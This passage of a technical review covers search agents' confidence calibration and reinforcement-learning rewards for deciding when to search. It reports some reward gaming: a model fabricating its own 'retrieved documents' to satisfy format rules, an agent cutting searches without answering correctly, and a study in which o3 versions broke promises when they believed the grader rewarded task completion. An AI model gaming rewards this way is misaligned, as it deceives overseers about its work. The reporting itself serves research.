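| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Dense retriever | 28.7% | 44.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Dense retriever | 36.1% | 12.8 |
| GPT-5 | BM25 | 55.9% | 13.5 |
| GPT-5 | Dense retriever | 70.1% | 9.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | BM25 | 71.4% | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | BM25 with clue search | 76.9% | 4.0 |
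| GPT-5.5 | BM25 | 83.1% | 15.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | BM25 with clue search | 90.5% | 7.6 |

With BM25, the 2025 agents' calibration errors ranged from about 13 points for o3 to 69 for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were about equally accurate with the dense retriever, but GPT-4.1's calibration error was more than four times as large, so accuracy did not determine calibration. Chen and colleagues also report that more reasoning tends to improve calibration. It did for the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss model, but the 120-billion-parameter model's calibration hardly changed with the dense retriever and got slightly worse with BM25.

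The 2026 calibration errors, between 4 and 16 points, are much lower than most of the 2025 ones, but the newer agents may not be better at telling which of their answers are wrong. An overconfident agent's calibration error can fall just because its accuracy rises. When the clue search raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 7.4 points, its calibration error fell by 8.1. An agent that stated 98.5% confidence on every question would have shown nearly the same drop, from 15.4 to 8.0, even though its confidence would be useless for finding mistakes. Neither paper reports AUROC, which would show whether the newer agents are better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

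Small differences between the two papers' results also mean little. For o3 with BM25, Chen and colleagues give a calibration error of 12.6, while Hamidi Rad and colleagues list 39.1.

Hamidi Rad and colleagues also traced the 79 questions that GPT-5.5 still got wrong with the clue search. For three of them, no search returned a document containing the answer. For 44, a search returned such a document but the agent never looked at even a preview of it, and for nine, the agent saw a preview but did not use the document. For the other 23, it opened or cited the right document and still answered wrongly. A detector that flagged only searches that failed to return the answer would therefore have missed nearly all of these errors.

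### Confidence in a research report

Readers of a long report need to know which claims to check. *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (Yuan, Wang and Lei, 2026) presents an agent that breaks a topic into smaller questions and gives a confidence score after each step of searching or reading. A component trained together with the model produces these scores, which should rise when the evidence supports the current conclusion and fall when it is missing or contradictory.

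In a printed example, the agent researches the investor Duan Yongping. It reports a confidence of 3, apparently out of 10, after a search whose results include his three rules: do not short, do not borrow money, and do not touch what you don't understand. It then opens the page containing the rules, and its confidence rises to 8. Its confidence drops to 5 after another search, on his approach to value investing, and rises to 6 after it reads one of those results.

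Opening the page raised the agent's confidence from 3 to 8, even though the page contained only the sentence that the agent had already seen in the search results. One example cannot show how often this error happens, but a score based on evidence should avoid it.

On a benchmark of difficult search questions, the agent had a normalised calibration error of 0.34, slightly lower than the 0.36 of the best alternative, Claude 4 Sonnet. The worst model tested had an error of 0.53. These figures are for answers to separate questions. For the reports, Yuan and colleagues offer only case studies, in which the agent gave higher confidence scores to claims about figures and scientific facts than to claims about philosophy or policy. This seems reasonable, but it doesn't show that claims with high scores are more often true.

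### Does searching itself inflate confidence?

*The Confidence Dichotomy* compared Qwen2.5-3B's confidence when it answered from memory, was prompted to use a search tool, and was trained to use one. To keep the comparison fair, the paper averaged confidence only over questions that the model got wrong in all three setups. On Natural Questions, average confidence was 88% from memory, 90% with prompting and 95% with training. On HotpotQA, it was 86%, 91% and 97%. By contrast, giving the model a code interpreter for mathematics problems lowered its confidence in wrong answers, from 97% to 87% on one set.

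Searching made this model surer of its mistakes, but its overall calibration may not have suffered. On Natural Questions, training with search also raised accuracy from 15.5% to 43.1%. If the model was about as confident in its correct answers as in its wrong ones, the gap between its confidence and accuracy shrank from 72 points to 52 on Natural Questions but grew from 67 to 69 on HotpotQA, where accuracy rose less. Search seems to harm calibration when it raises confidence more than accuracy.

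Evidence from other tasks is also mixed. *TimeSeek* (2026), a study of agents that forecast events, found that search helped with questions about economics and sports but was often neutral or harmful for those about politics and about science and technology. It cites Lacombe and colleagues (2025), who found better calibration with search in general question answering.

*Beyond Confidence* (Kook, So and colleagues, 2026) found that search agents copy most of their words from documents they have retrieved. A model can easily predict a word that is already in its prompt, so copied words raise confidence scores based on token probabilities, whether or not they help answer the question. Kook and colleagues call this copy inflation.

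In one study, the agent Tongyi-DeepResearch ran eight times on each BrowseComp-Plus question. In the median run, 93% of the content tokens also appeared in the retrieved documents. Copied tokens had an average log-probability 0.5 higher than other tokens, so their probability was typically about 1.6 times as high. Even on questions where all eight runs were wrong, the agent's average confidence score was 87% of its highest level.

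Removing the documents from the prompt reduced the log-probabilities of copied tokens about twice as much as those of other tokens, which supports copying as an explanation for the inflated score. But excluding copied tokens from the score did not make it better at separating right answers from wrong ones, so copying cannot be the only problem. The inflated score was still informative, with an AUROC of 0.837 over all the runs. Its main weakness was that it gave similar values to different runs on the same question, so it was of little help in choosing which of eight answers to trust.

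Kook and colleagues therefore tried a score that ignores the model's probabilities and checks the answer against the documents:

score = max_d |words in the answer that also occur in *d*| / |words in the answer|,

where *d* runs over the documents the agent retrieved. If an answer has 20 different words and 15 of them occur in a single document, it scores at least 0.75. Numbers and names carried most of the signal, since wrong answers more often contained ones that the best-matching document did not. This score had an AUROC of 0.908. Using it to weight the votes of the eight runs gave 71.1% accuracy, compared with 65.7% for the probability-based score and 62.0% for a simple majority. On an easier benchmark, the gain over the probability-based score was at most a few points and sometimes zero. An answer can also match a document that is irrelevant to the question, so the score measures support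 in the results, not truth.

Another approach is to train the agent to state better confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* did this by adding the stated confidence *q* to the reward:

right answer: 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − *q*)²)

wrong answer: −β₂*q*².

A right answer always earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0, so the agent cannot gain by giving a wrong answer and admitting that it is unsure. If its chance of being right is *p*, it earns the most on average by stating

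*q* = β₁*p* / (β₁*p* + β₂(1 − *p*)).

When β₁ and β₂ are equal, an agent earns the highest reward by stating its actual chance of being right, *p*, as its confidence. If β₂ is twice β₁, an agent with an even chance of being right earns the highest reward by stating a confidence of one third.

Training three Qwen models with rewards for calibration cut calibration error by up to 68% compared with the baseline methods. It also raised AUROC by up to 17%, which lowering every confidence figure by the same amount could not have done. The calibration improvement carried over from a local copy of Wikipedia to live web search, where results are noisier. The largest model had 7 billion parameters.

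## What does a reward for correct answers teach an agent about when to search?

Search-R1 and R1-Searcher, the agents in many of the experiments so far, learned to search by reinforcement learning, in which training software scores a model's attempts at questions and adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The main reward depended only on the final answer, with no penalty for searching. Under such a reward, an agent usually does best by searching on every question, whether or not it knows the answer, and in one test Search-R1 did so. Penalizing searches changes this, but it can also teach a small model to skip searches it needs.

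### Training the two agents

The simplest algorithm to follow is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), one of two that Jin and colleagues tried for Search-R1. For each question, the model produces a group of trajectories, say five. Each trajectory gets a reward *rᵢ*, and its advantage is

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes the text of runs with a positive advantage more likely and that of runs with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose one of five runs on a question gets the right answer and a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the right run has an advantage of +2 and each wrong run has −0.5. Everything the model wrote in the right run becomes more likely, including its search queries, whether or not they helped. If all five runs are right or all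 five are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

Search-R1's default algorithm, PPO, compares each run with a second network's estimate of the expected reward instead of with a group average. R1-Searcher makes 16 attempts per question and uses Reinforce++, which, like GRPO, needs no second network. Each algorithm makes runs that do better than expected more likely. Both agents' training also excludes the retrieved passages from the model's updates, since the model did not write them. Without this exclusion, Search-R1's average accuracy fell from 43.1% to 34.3%.

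Search-R1's reward is the exact-match score of its final answer, 1 or 0. The model gets no reward for searching, reasoning well or following the required format. The prompt does encourage searching a little, by allowing the model to search "as many times as you want".

R1-Searcher's reward is less pure. As Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Searcher*, describe it, training has two stages. In the first, which used 350 questions, the reward was

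0.5 (if the model searched at least once) + 0.5 (if the format was correct).

In the first stage, the reward did not depend on the answer. A well-formatted run scored 1 if it made a pointless search and answered wrongly, but only 0.5 if it answered correctly from memory. The second stage dropped the reward for searching and instead used the answer's F1 score, minus 2 if the format was wrong.

The format rules had to be strict because the model found ways around them. In some runs, for example, it wrote its own "retrieved documents" without sending a query.

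Song and colleagues also chose training questions that gave R1-Searcher little practice at answering without search. They had a Qwen model with a search tool attempt each question repeatedly, and kept only those that took at least ten attempts to get right. A model trained on these 8,148 questions would rarely have seen one that it could reliably answer from memory.

### Why searching every time earns the most

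If the reward depends only on the answer, the search cost in the earlier cost-benefit rule is zero. Searching is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a right answer with a search, *p₁*, is higher than the chance without one, *p₀*.

Suppose an agent has a solve rate of 0.9 on a question, and searching raises its chance of a right answer to 0.95. It earns 0.90 on average if it answers alone and 0.95 if it searches, so it should search even though it almost certainly knows the answer. On a question with a solve rate of 0.1 that searching raises to 0.15, the gain is also 0.05. The reward therefore gives the agent the same incentive to search on both questions, although the agent knows only the first answer.

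An agent that can tell the two kinds of question apart may even earn less. Suppose that half of all questions are easy (0.9 alone, 0.95 with search) and half are hard (0.1 alone, 0.6 with search):

| Policy | Average reward, free searches | Average reward, each search costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Search only on hard questions | 0.750 | 0.700 |
| Always search | 0.775 | 0.675 |

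With free searches, the selective agent loses to the one that always searches. It comes out ahead only when searches cost something.

This argument assumes that searching never lowers the chance of a right answer, which is not quite true. In the earlier comparison of search triggers, retrieved passages often led Llama 3.1 8B to drop correct answers. On such questions, an outcome reward favours answering without searching. But training can also teach the agent to disregard bad passages, so that searching no longer does harm. If searching doesn't affect whether the answer is right, the reward is the same either way, so the agent will probably follow whatever habit it learned on other questions.

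An outcome reward does not guarantee that the agent learns to search, though. If the agent searches with probability *q*, its average reward is *q p₁* + (1 − *q*)*p₀*. Training adjusts the log-odds of searching at a pace proportional to the slope of this reward,

*q*(1 − *q*)(*p₁* − *p₀*).

When *q* is 0.01, this is about 25 times smaller than when *q* is 0.5, so a model that hardly ever searches learns very slowly that searching helps. It may also search badly at first, which makes *p₁* − *p₀* small or negative. This would explain why, when Song and colleagues skipped the first stage for a Llama model, the model stopped searching altogether and answered everything from memory. The reward for searching seems to have been a way to get the model to start searching.

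Jin and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 made more searches as training went on. *R1-Searcher++* (2025) reports that, by the end of training, Search-R1 averaged 3.42 searches per question on four datasets whose questions need several facts, compared with 2.30 for R1-Searcher. Search-R1 searched more even though it earned no reward for searching itself, while R1-Searcher had at one point earned half its reward that way.

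*OTC* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) provides similar evidence from model size. It retrained Search-R1 in two sizes, and on Natural Questions the version with 3 billion parameters averaged 1.7 searches while the one with 7 billion averaged 3.3. These may be single training runs, so the exact ratio means little, but a larger model knows more and should search less if ignorance drives the searches.

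An example from Song and colleagues shows why it is hard to infer self-knowledge from a successful search. The question was when the last king from Britain's House of Hanover died. A model trained to imitate good runs wrongly recalled that the king was George III, looked up when he died and answered 1820. The model trained by reinforcement learning searched for the king's name first, found William IV, and correctly answered 20 June 1837. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that reinforcement learning makes a model better at searching when it doesn't know the answer. But a model that began every run with a search would have behaved the same way and been right without recognising a gap in its knowledge.

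An agent that always searches is doing what its training rewarded. We can't tell from this behaviour whether it could recognise questions it can answer without searching, because training gave it no reason to use that ability.

Broader evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can tie a model's behaviour to its reward rather than to the purpose behind it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run without safety training. Using invented documents, they fine-tuned one copy of each version to believe that its grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and another copy to believe the reverse. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports a test in which finishing the task meant breaking a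 promise. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded completion and 9% if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking only if it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader wants. Explaining Search-R1 doesn't require an effect this strong, because a habit of searching can form without any such belief.

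### Scoring the decision not to search

In *ADASEARCH*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how well an agent's decisions about whether to search matched its ability to answer from memory. If the agent did not search on a question, they checked its answer. If it did, they made it answer again under a prompt that ruled out searching.

| | Can answer alone | Cannot answer alone |
|---|---|---|
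| Did not search | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP): under-search |
| Searched | False negative (FN): over-search | True negative (TN) |

Their awareness score is the F1 of the decision not to search. Precision is the share of unsearched questions that the agent got right, and recall is the share of questions it could answer alone that it left unsearched. Combining them gives

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

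which they multiply by 100.

In a test on seven question-answering datasets, the published 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 searched on every question, including the 27.6% it was judged able to answer alone. It scored 0 because it had no true positives, which here are questions where it correctly chose not to search.

The second figure is uncertain. Lin and colleagues compared Search-R1 with a model that Jin and colleagues had trained without a search tool, and that model's accuracy was also exactly 27.6%. This may be a coincidence, or Lin and colleagues may have used that model's accuracy instead of measuring Search-R1 separately. Search-R1 would score 0 either way, but it might know somewhat less than 27.6% of the answers, since its training did not prepare it to answer from memory.

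The paper also miscalculates the score of the model without search. This model answers every question without searching, so its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.276. The formula therefore gives an awareness score of 2 × 0.276 / 1.276, or about 43 out of 100 (about 42 if the scores for the seven datasets are averaged). The paper reports 27.6, which is the model's accuracy.

The correction shows how much the score favors agents that don't search. A model with no search tool scores 43, even though it makes no decisions about searching and so cannot show any awareness. An agent that always searches doesn't distinguish between questions either, but it scores 0. A high score should therefore be compared with what the same model would score by never searching.

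### Putting a price on each search

The obvious remedy is to penalize searches during training. The best-known method is optimal tool calls (OTC), from Wang and colleagues. They assume that each model has an optimal number of searches for each question, the fewest it needs to answer correctly, and they give a smaller reward for correct answers that take more.

In the version for PPO, a right answer after *m* searches earns

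cos(*mπ* / (2*m* + 4)),

where 4 is the maximum number of searches, and a wrong answer earns nothing. The reward is 1 with no searches, 0.87 with one, 0.71 with two, 0.59 with three and 0.50 with four. A single search is worthwhile if 0.87 × *p₁* > *p₀*. At a solve rate of 0.9, no search can satisfy this, while at 0.1, any search that raises the chance above about 0.12 does. Unlike Search-R1's reward, this one gives the agent a reason to distinguish what it knows from what it doesn't.

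Wang and colleagues multiply the reward for a right answer by a bonus for few searches. They do this because when they added the two instead, the model learned to increase its reward by searching less, without getting the answers right.

The version for GRPO estimates the optimal number, *n*, as the fewest searches in any correct run so far on that question. If *n* is 0, the reward is the same as before. Otherwise, a right answer earns

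sin(*mπ* / (*m* + *n*)),

which is 1 when *m* = *n* and falls as *m* grows. A question that needs two searches therefore pays in full for two, but only 0.87 for four.

One lucky guess can make this estimate too low. Suppose a model has a solve rate of 0.1 and attempts the question five times without searching. There is a 41% chance that at least one attempt succeeds, and *n* is then 0 for the rest of training, although the model is wrong nine times in ten. *CARE-PO* (2026) makes the related criticism that the estimate drifts because it comes from the model's own runs while the model is changing. It also points out that a developer who wants a different balance between accuracy and searching must retrain the model.

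These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, with accuracy in per cent and the average number of searches per question:

| Dataset | Search-R1: accuracy | Searches | OTC with PPO: accuracy | Searches | OTC with GRPO: accuracy | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.9 | 3.28 | 44.6 | 1.04 | 44.4 | 0.99 |
| TriviaQA | 59.6 | 3.35 | 62.3 | 1.07 | 59.7 | 0.43 |
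| PopQA | 42.0 | 3.32 | 42.5 | 1.08 | 43.1 | 0.74 |
| HotpotQA | 38.0 | 3.74 | 38.3 | 1.46 | 36.6 | 1.01 |
| 2Wiki | 32.6 | 4.12 | 36.3 | 1.87 | 31.1 | 0.94 |
| MuSiQue | 13.5 | 4.29 | 15.2 | 1.94 | 13.0 | 1.22 |
| Bamboogle | 37.5 | 3.64 | 39.1 | 1.83 | 25.0 | 0.78 |

With PPO, OTC cut Search-R1's searches by at least half on every dataset and lost almost no accuracy, so most of those searches were unnecessary. For example, when asked whether Giuseppe Verdi and Ambroise Thomas were both opera composers, Search-R1 searched for Verdi, then for Thomas, then for the question itself. The OTC agent trained with PPO searched once, and the one trained with GRPO named operas by both men and answered without searching. Wang and colleagues attribute the redundant searches to the lack of any penalty for them, which fits the argument from the cost-benefit rule.

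An agent can search less without getting better at deciding which questions need a search. An average of 1.04 searches on Natural Questions could come from an agent that searches exactly once on nearly every question, in which case it has learned to avoid repeated searches but not to recognise what it knows. The GRPO version seems more selective. It averaged 0.43 searches on TriviaQA, the dataset on which models of this size know the most, so it answered at least 57% of those questions without searching. However, its accuracy on Bamboogle fell by a third, which may be an early sign of under-search, although the difference is only eight answers out of 64 questions.

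Wang and colleagues changed the prompt as well as the reward. The original prompt allowed unlimited searches, while the new one told the agent to "make every search call count". Some of the reduction may come from the new wording, but they do not report how much.

They also argue that the penalty need not reduce accuracy, but their proof covers only a model that can get every question right. A real model faces a trade-off. If *p₀* is 0.5 and *p₁* is 0.55, one search lowers the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.48, so the agent earns more by answering without searching, even though it makes more errors. A later version of the paper, *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Language Model to Act Efficiently*, reports a maximum reduction in tool calls of 68.3%, down from 73.1% in the earlier version, and describes accuracy as comparable "especially for the larger models".

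### Which reward teaches the best decisions?

Lin and colleagues compared several rewards on two smaller models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B. They trained all the agents with GRPO on 8,192 questions and allowed up to three searches. Before training, each model could answer half of the questions correctly at least half the time without searching.

Under the simplest penalty, a right answer earned 1 minus 0.05 for each search, and a wrong answer earned 0. Lin and colleagues call this conceptually identical to OTC, though it penalizes a first search less than half as much as OTC does.

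Another reward gave 1 for a right answer, plus a bonus of 0.5 if the agent searched when its solve rate on the question was below 0.5, or didn't search when the rate was 0.5 or higher. The paper also tested IKEA, which combines a penalty with a bonus. The paper's own method, AdaSearch, trains the decision to search separately from answering.

The table shows average accuracy and awareness over the seven datasets. For the models without search, the paper repeats the accuracy figures (23.1 and 29.6) as the awareness scores, so the table instead gives the awareness scores that the formula implies.

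| Training | Qwen: accuracy | Qwen: awareness | Llama: accuracy | Llama: awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only, no search tool | 23.1 | about 36 | 29.6 | about 44 |
| Right answers only, with search (Search-R1) | 38.1 | 0.1 | 40.7 | 2.1 |
| Penalty per search | 33.2 | 47.3 | 36.2 | 53.4 |
| Bonus for a suitable decision | 34.1 | 51.3 | 36.6 | 55.8 |
| AdaSearch | 36.0 | 54.0 | 39.0 | 60.6 |

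Search-R1 was the most accurate with both models and had almost no awareness, as expected if constant searching earns the most reward when searching carries no penalty. Every method that made the agent more selective also made it less accurate. The corrected scores in the first row reduce the apparent gains in awareness. For Qwen, the per-search penalty improves awareness by about 11 points over never searching, rather than 47 points over Search-R1.

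The penalty lowered Qwen's accuracy by nearly five points because it trained the model to search too little. Compared with the other methods, it led to the fewest unnecessary searches but many more wrong answers from memory. When Lin and colleagues raised the penalty from 0.05 to as much as 0.25, Qwen searched less and its accuracy fell further. Its awareness score still rose because Qwen skipped the search on more of the questions it could answer from memory, which the score rewards. Its precision hardly changed, so it had not become better at picking those questions.

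The way GRPO computes advantages probably explains how a penalty of only 0.05 could do this. By the cost-benefit rule, an agent with a solve rate of 0.1 should still search if that raises its chance of answering correctly above about 0.105. But GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group mean by the standard deviation, so a tiny difference in reward can produce large advantages. Suppose all five runs on an easy question are right, four of them after one search and one without searching. The rewards are 0.95 four times and 1 once, with a mean of 0.96 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The run without a search has an advantage of +2 and the others −0.5, the same as in the first example, where one run was right and four were wrong.

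Hard questions do little to stop the agent from learning to search less. If every run on a question is wrong, all the rewards are zero whether or not the agent searched, so it gets no encouragement to keep searching. Easy questions made up half of the training set. A small model that cannot sharply separate easy questions from hard ones will tend to search less on both.

This may also be why the penalty looks worse here than in the OTC results, where the 7-billion-parameter model lost little accuracy. Wang and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model did lose accuracy when trained with PPO, falling from 40.3% to 35.5% on Natural Questions. But when trained with GRPO, it did better than Search-R1, so model size cannot be the whole explanation.

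Penalties that take the difficulty of the question into account seem to harm performance less. *AdaTIR* (2026) compared one with OTC on mathematics problems, where the tool was a code interpreter. OTC lowered accuracy, by 14.2% in one case. The difficulty-aware penalty raised it by 6.6 percentage points on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, while cutting tool calls by 44.4%. That gain is only two more right answers. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) tested another difficulty-aware penalty on nine benchmarks in mathematics and question answering. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it improved average performance by 7.27% over ordinary GRPO and reduced tool calls by 18.33%.

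The bonus for a suitable decision did slightly better than the plain penalty, but it has faults too. Lin and colleagues calculated the solve rates before training and suspect that the rates became outdated as the model improved. The bonus also does not depend on how much a search would help. If *p₀* is 0.6 and *p₁* is 0.9, answering alone earns 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 on average and searching earns 0.9, so the reward teaches the agent to give up 30 points of accuracy.

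### Training the decision separately

AdaSearch does not penalise the model for searching. In its first stage, the model practises each question under two prompts, one that allows searching and one that requires an answer from memory. Under both prompts, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, so the model learns to answer both ways without having to choose whether to search.

The second stage teaches the model to choose whether to search. Lin and colleagues have the updated model answer each training question several times from memory, then label the question "yes" if at least half the answers are correct and "no" otherwise. The model then has to reason about whether its knowledge is sufficient and end with "yes" or "no", earning a reward of 1 if it matches the label. The reward is still for a correct answer, but the question is now about the model itself, so always searching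 no longer earns the most.

In use, the agent first decides whether to answer from memory or search, then starts afresh with the corresponding prompt. AdaSearch searched 34–38% less than Search-R1. The benefit carried over to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, where AdaSearch scored 2.1 points higher in accuracy and 4.2 higher in awareness than training with the per-search penalty. Replacing the dense retriever with BM25 lowered accuracy but left awareness about the same, as it should if the agent is judging its own memory.

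Reasoning before the decision may also help. Lin and colleagues used imitation to train a version that writes only the label. With Qwen, it was slightly more accurate than AdaSearch, but with Llama it was worse on both accuracy and awareness. Its awareness fell furthest behind on difficult datasets unlike the training questions.

These results show that models of this size can learn to tell, better than chance, which questions they can answer, so Search-R1's score of 0 doesn't reflect a general limit of small models. The results don't establish that Search-R1 had this ability but didn't use it, because AdaSearch taught the ability with thousands of labelled examples.

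The ability is also quite modest. When the Qwen version of AdaSearch chose to answer from memory, it was right only 45% of the time. That is about twice the 23% that a similar model got right by answering everything from memory, but most of these answers were still wrong. Part of the problem may be the training set, in which the model could answer half of the questions from memory, roughly twice the share in the test sets. A model trained on such a mixture may well choose to answer from memory too often.

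A stricter label helps somewhat. When Lin and colleagues required a solve rate of 0.9 instead of 0.5, precision rose from 45% to 56% and overall accuracy from 36.0% to 36.8%. The agent also searched more, 1.21 times per question instead of 1.08, and answered without searching on 41% of the questions it could have handled alone, down from 69%. Its awareness score fell from 54.0 to 46.2, even though it answered more questions correctly.

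## Can a search reward be tied to what the model knows?

Rewarding an agent only for correct answers teaches it to search on every question, and adding a fixed penalty for each search can teach it to search too little. A more precise reward would penalise only the searches the model does not need, which requires an estimate of what it knows. Researchers have built several such rewards since 2025. Some agents trained this way search clearly less on questions they can answer from memory than on other questions, but one of the more selective agents still searched on 46% of the questions it could have answered from memory.

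### Sorting the questions before training

In *Reinforced Internal-External Knowledge Synergistic Reasoning for Efficient Adaptive Search Agent*, Huang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) estimate the model's limits once, before training their agent, IKEA. They label a question easy if the model answers it correctly in any of several attempts without search, and hard otherwise. The training set contains equal numbers of easy and hard questions.

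The label does not enter the reward, which follows the same rule on every question. A right answer after *m* searches earns

1 + 0.6 × (1 − *m*/3),

or 1.6 with no searches, 1.4 with one, 1.2 with two and 1 with three. A wrong answer earns 0.05 if the agent searched and 0 if it did not. One search is therefore worthwhile when

1.4*p₁* + 0.05(1 − *p₁*) > 1.6*p₀*.

If searching gives a 60% chance of a right answer, the agent should search whenever its chance without search is below about 54%.

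The 0.05 gives an agent a reason to keep searching on questions where all its runs fail, which simple penalties do not. Under IKEA's reward, failed runs that searched score slightly higher than those that didn't, and GRPO magnifies small differences. When Huang and colleagues removed this part of the reward from a 3-billion-parameter agent, its searches fell from 1.07 to 0.89 per question and its reported accuracy from 48.4% to 43.2%. The drop in accuracy is probably overstated, because the average includes a score of 0.21% on one set of questions where other versions of the agent scored 17–25%. That score is probably a misprint for 21%, which would raise the average to 45.8%.

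The mix of training questions also affects how often agents search and how accurate they are. Agents trained only on easy questions averaged 0.49 searches, and those trained only on hard ones averaged 1.44. Both were less accurate than the agent trained on a mixture of the two.

The table gives averages over four datasets, with the test questions also sorted into easy and hard:

| Starting model | Agent | Accuracy | Searches on easy questions | Searches on hard questions |
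|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, instruction-tuned | Search-R1 | 45.9% | 1.60 | 1.68 |
| 3B, instruction-tuned | IKEA | 48.4% | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| 7B, instruction-tuned | Search-R1 | 45.0% | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 7B, instruction-tuned | IKEA | 50.1% | 0.67 | 1.14 |
| 7B, base | IKEA | 51.1% | 1.01 | 1.08 |

IKEA beat Search-R1 with fewer searches, but most of the IKEA agents searched about once on every question, easy or hard. They had learned not to repeat searches, which requires no self-knowledge. Only the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter agent clearly searched more on hard questions than on easy ones. It also did this on PopQA, which was not in its training data, averaging 0.56 searches on easy questions and 1.09 on hard ones.

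### Sorting them again at every step

*SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the limits of the model's knowledge continually during training. For each question, the current model makes four runs without search and four with it. If at least two of the runs without search are right, the question counts as not needing search. If all four fail but at least one run with search succeeds, it counts as needing search. Any other question counts as undetermined.

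The reward is the answer's F1 score, minus a deduction that applies only when the answer is fully correct (F1 = 1). For a run with *N* searches, the deduction is

- 0.05 × *N* if the question needs no search
- 0.05 × max(0, *N* − *N*_min) if it needs search
- 0 if it is undetermined.

*N*_min is the smallest number of searches in any correct run with search enabled.

Suppose that the model names the capital of Australia correctly in three of its four runs without search. On "In which town was the composer of *The Planets* born?", all four of those runs fail, and the shortest correct run with search uses two searches. The rewards are then:

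| Outcome of the run | Capital of Australia | Composer's birthplace |
|---|---|---|
| Right without searching | 1.00 | – |
| Right after one search | 0.95 | – |
| Right after two searches | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Right after four searches | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Partly right (F1 of 0.67), any number of searches | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Two searches lower the reward by 0.10 on the first question and don't change it on the second. Searching less cannot raise the reward for a wrong or partly right run, so the agent has less incentive to guess.

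Tang and colleagues also delay the deductions. In the first stage of training, the agent's reward is just its F1 score, so that it learns to use search well. The deductions start when its performance on held-out questions stops improving. Applying them from the start lowered the 3-billion-parameter agent's accuracy from 45.8% to 40.9%.

The table compares SAAS with agents trained on the F1 score alone, across seven datasets. The last column shows how often each agent searched on questions it could answer from memory.

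| Model | Reward | Accuracy | Searches | Unnecessary searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | F1 only | 46.5% | 2.26 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SAAS | 45.8% | 1.13 | 60.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | F1 only | 50.2% | 2.94 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SAAS | 48.7% | 0.97 | 45.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | F1 only | 53.6% | 2.21 | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | SAAS | 52.8% | 1.25 | 47.5% |

The agents trained on F1 alone searched on every question they could have answered from memory, as the cost-benefit rule predicts when searching carries no penalty. With SAAS, agents searched on about half of these questions and made 43–67% fewer searches in total.

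The 7-billion-parameter agent lost 4.0 points of accuracy on HotpotQA, 3.3 on 2Wiki and 2.7 on MuSiQue, although Tang and colleagues describe accuracy as maintained. Questions in these three datasets need several facts, yet the agent averaged less than one search per question on HotpotQA. It lost no accuracy on TriviaQA, where most questions need only one fact.

The TriviaQA result is also good evidence that SAAS chose its searches well. It averaged 0.56 searches per question, so it answered at least 44% of the questions without searching. The untrained model got 55.7% right from memory, and the agent trained on F1 alone got 73.9% right with search. Skipping the search on a random 44% of questions should therefore have given an accuracy of about 66%, but SAAS scored 74.0%. Training probably improved the model's answers from memory, which would explain part of this gap, but probably not all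 of it.

### Trusting memory or the results

After a search, an agent also has to decide how far to trust what it found. *Trust Within?* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called KbPO. Before training, a frozen copy of the model answers each question five times without search, and it counts as knowing the answer if its solve rate is at least 0.6. To help pick clear training examples, KbPO also measures the average similarity between the five answers. It favours known questions with consistent answers and unknown questions with varied ones.

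During training, another language model scores the search results from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counts as useful. It also reads the agent's summary of the results to classify what the agent did. The agent earns a bonus for the behaviour that suits the case:

| Useful results? | Known answer? | Rewarded behaviour | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Combine results and memory | 1.0 |
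| Yes | No | Rely on the results | 1.0 |
| No | Yes | Rely on memory | 0.2 |
| No | No | Decline to answer | 0.5 |

Ignoring useful results costs 0.5, and answering with neither source costs 1. The whole reward is

F1 of the answer + 0.2 × (bonuses and penalties),

where the second term also includes small rewards for using the right format.

All four cases depend on the quality of the results, so they arise only after a search. KbPO therefore trains an agent more in which source to trust than in when to search.

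Feng and colleagues report a failure rate, which is 100 minus the sum of the F1 score and the percentage of questions the agent declined. Averaged over nine benchmarks, KbPO's failure rate with the 7-billion-parameter model was 58.0%, compared with 69.3% for Search-R1. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the rates were 64.3% and 72.2%. However, every refusal counts as a success, so an agent that declined every question would have a failure rate of zero.

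The smaller KbPO agent had an average F1 of 21.6 and declined 14.1% of questions. Search-R1's F1 and refusal rate added up to 27.8, so its F1 was higher than KbPO's unless it declined more than about 6% of questions. On a tenth benchmark, XBench, KbPO answered 55% of the questions but had an F1 of zero.

Better evidence for the bonuses comes from a test in which removing them lowered average F1 on five datasets from 28.1 to 20.8. Refusals score zero on this measure. The agent trained only on questions based on HotpotQA and 2Wiki, and three of the five datasets were new to it. *BAPO* (2026) also aims to make search agents admit when they cannot reach an answer.

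### Labels that go stale

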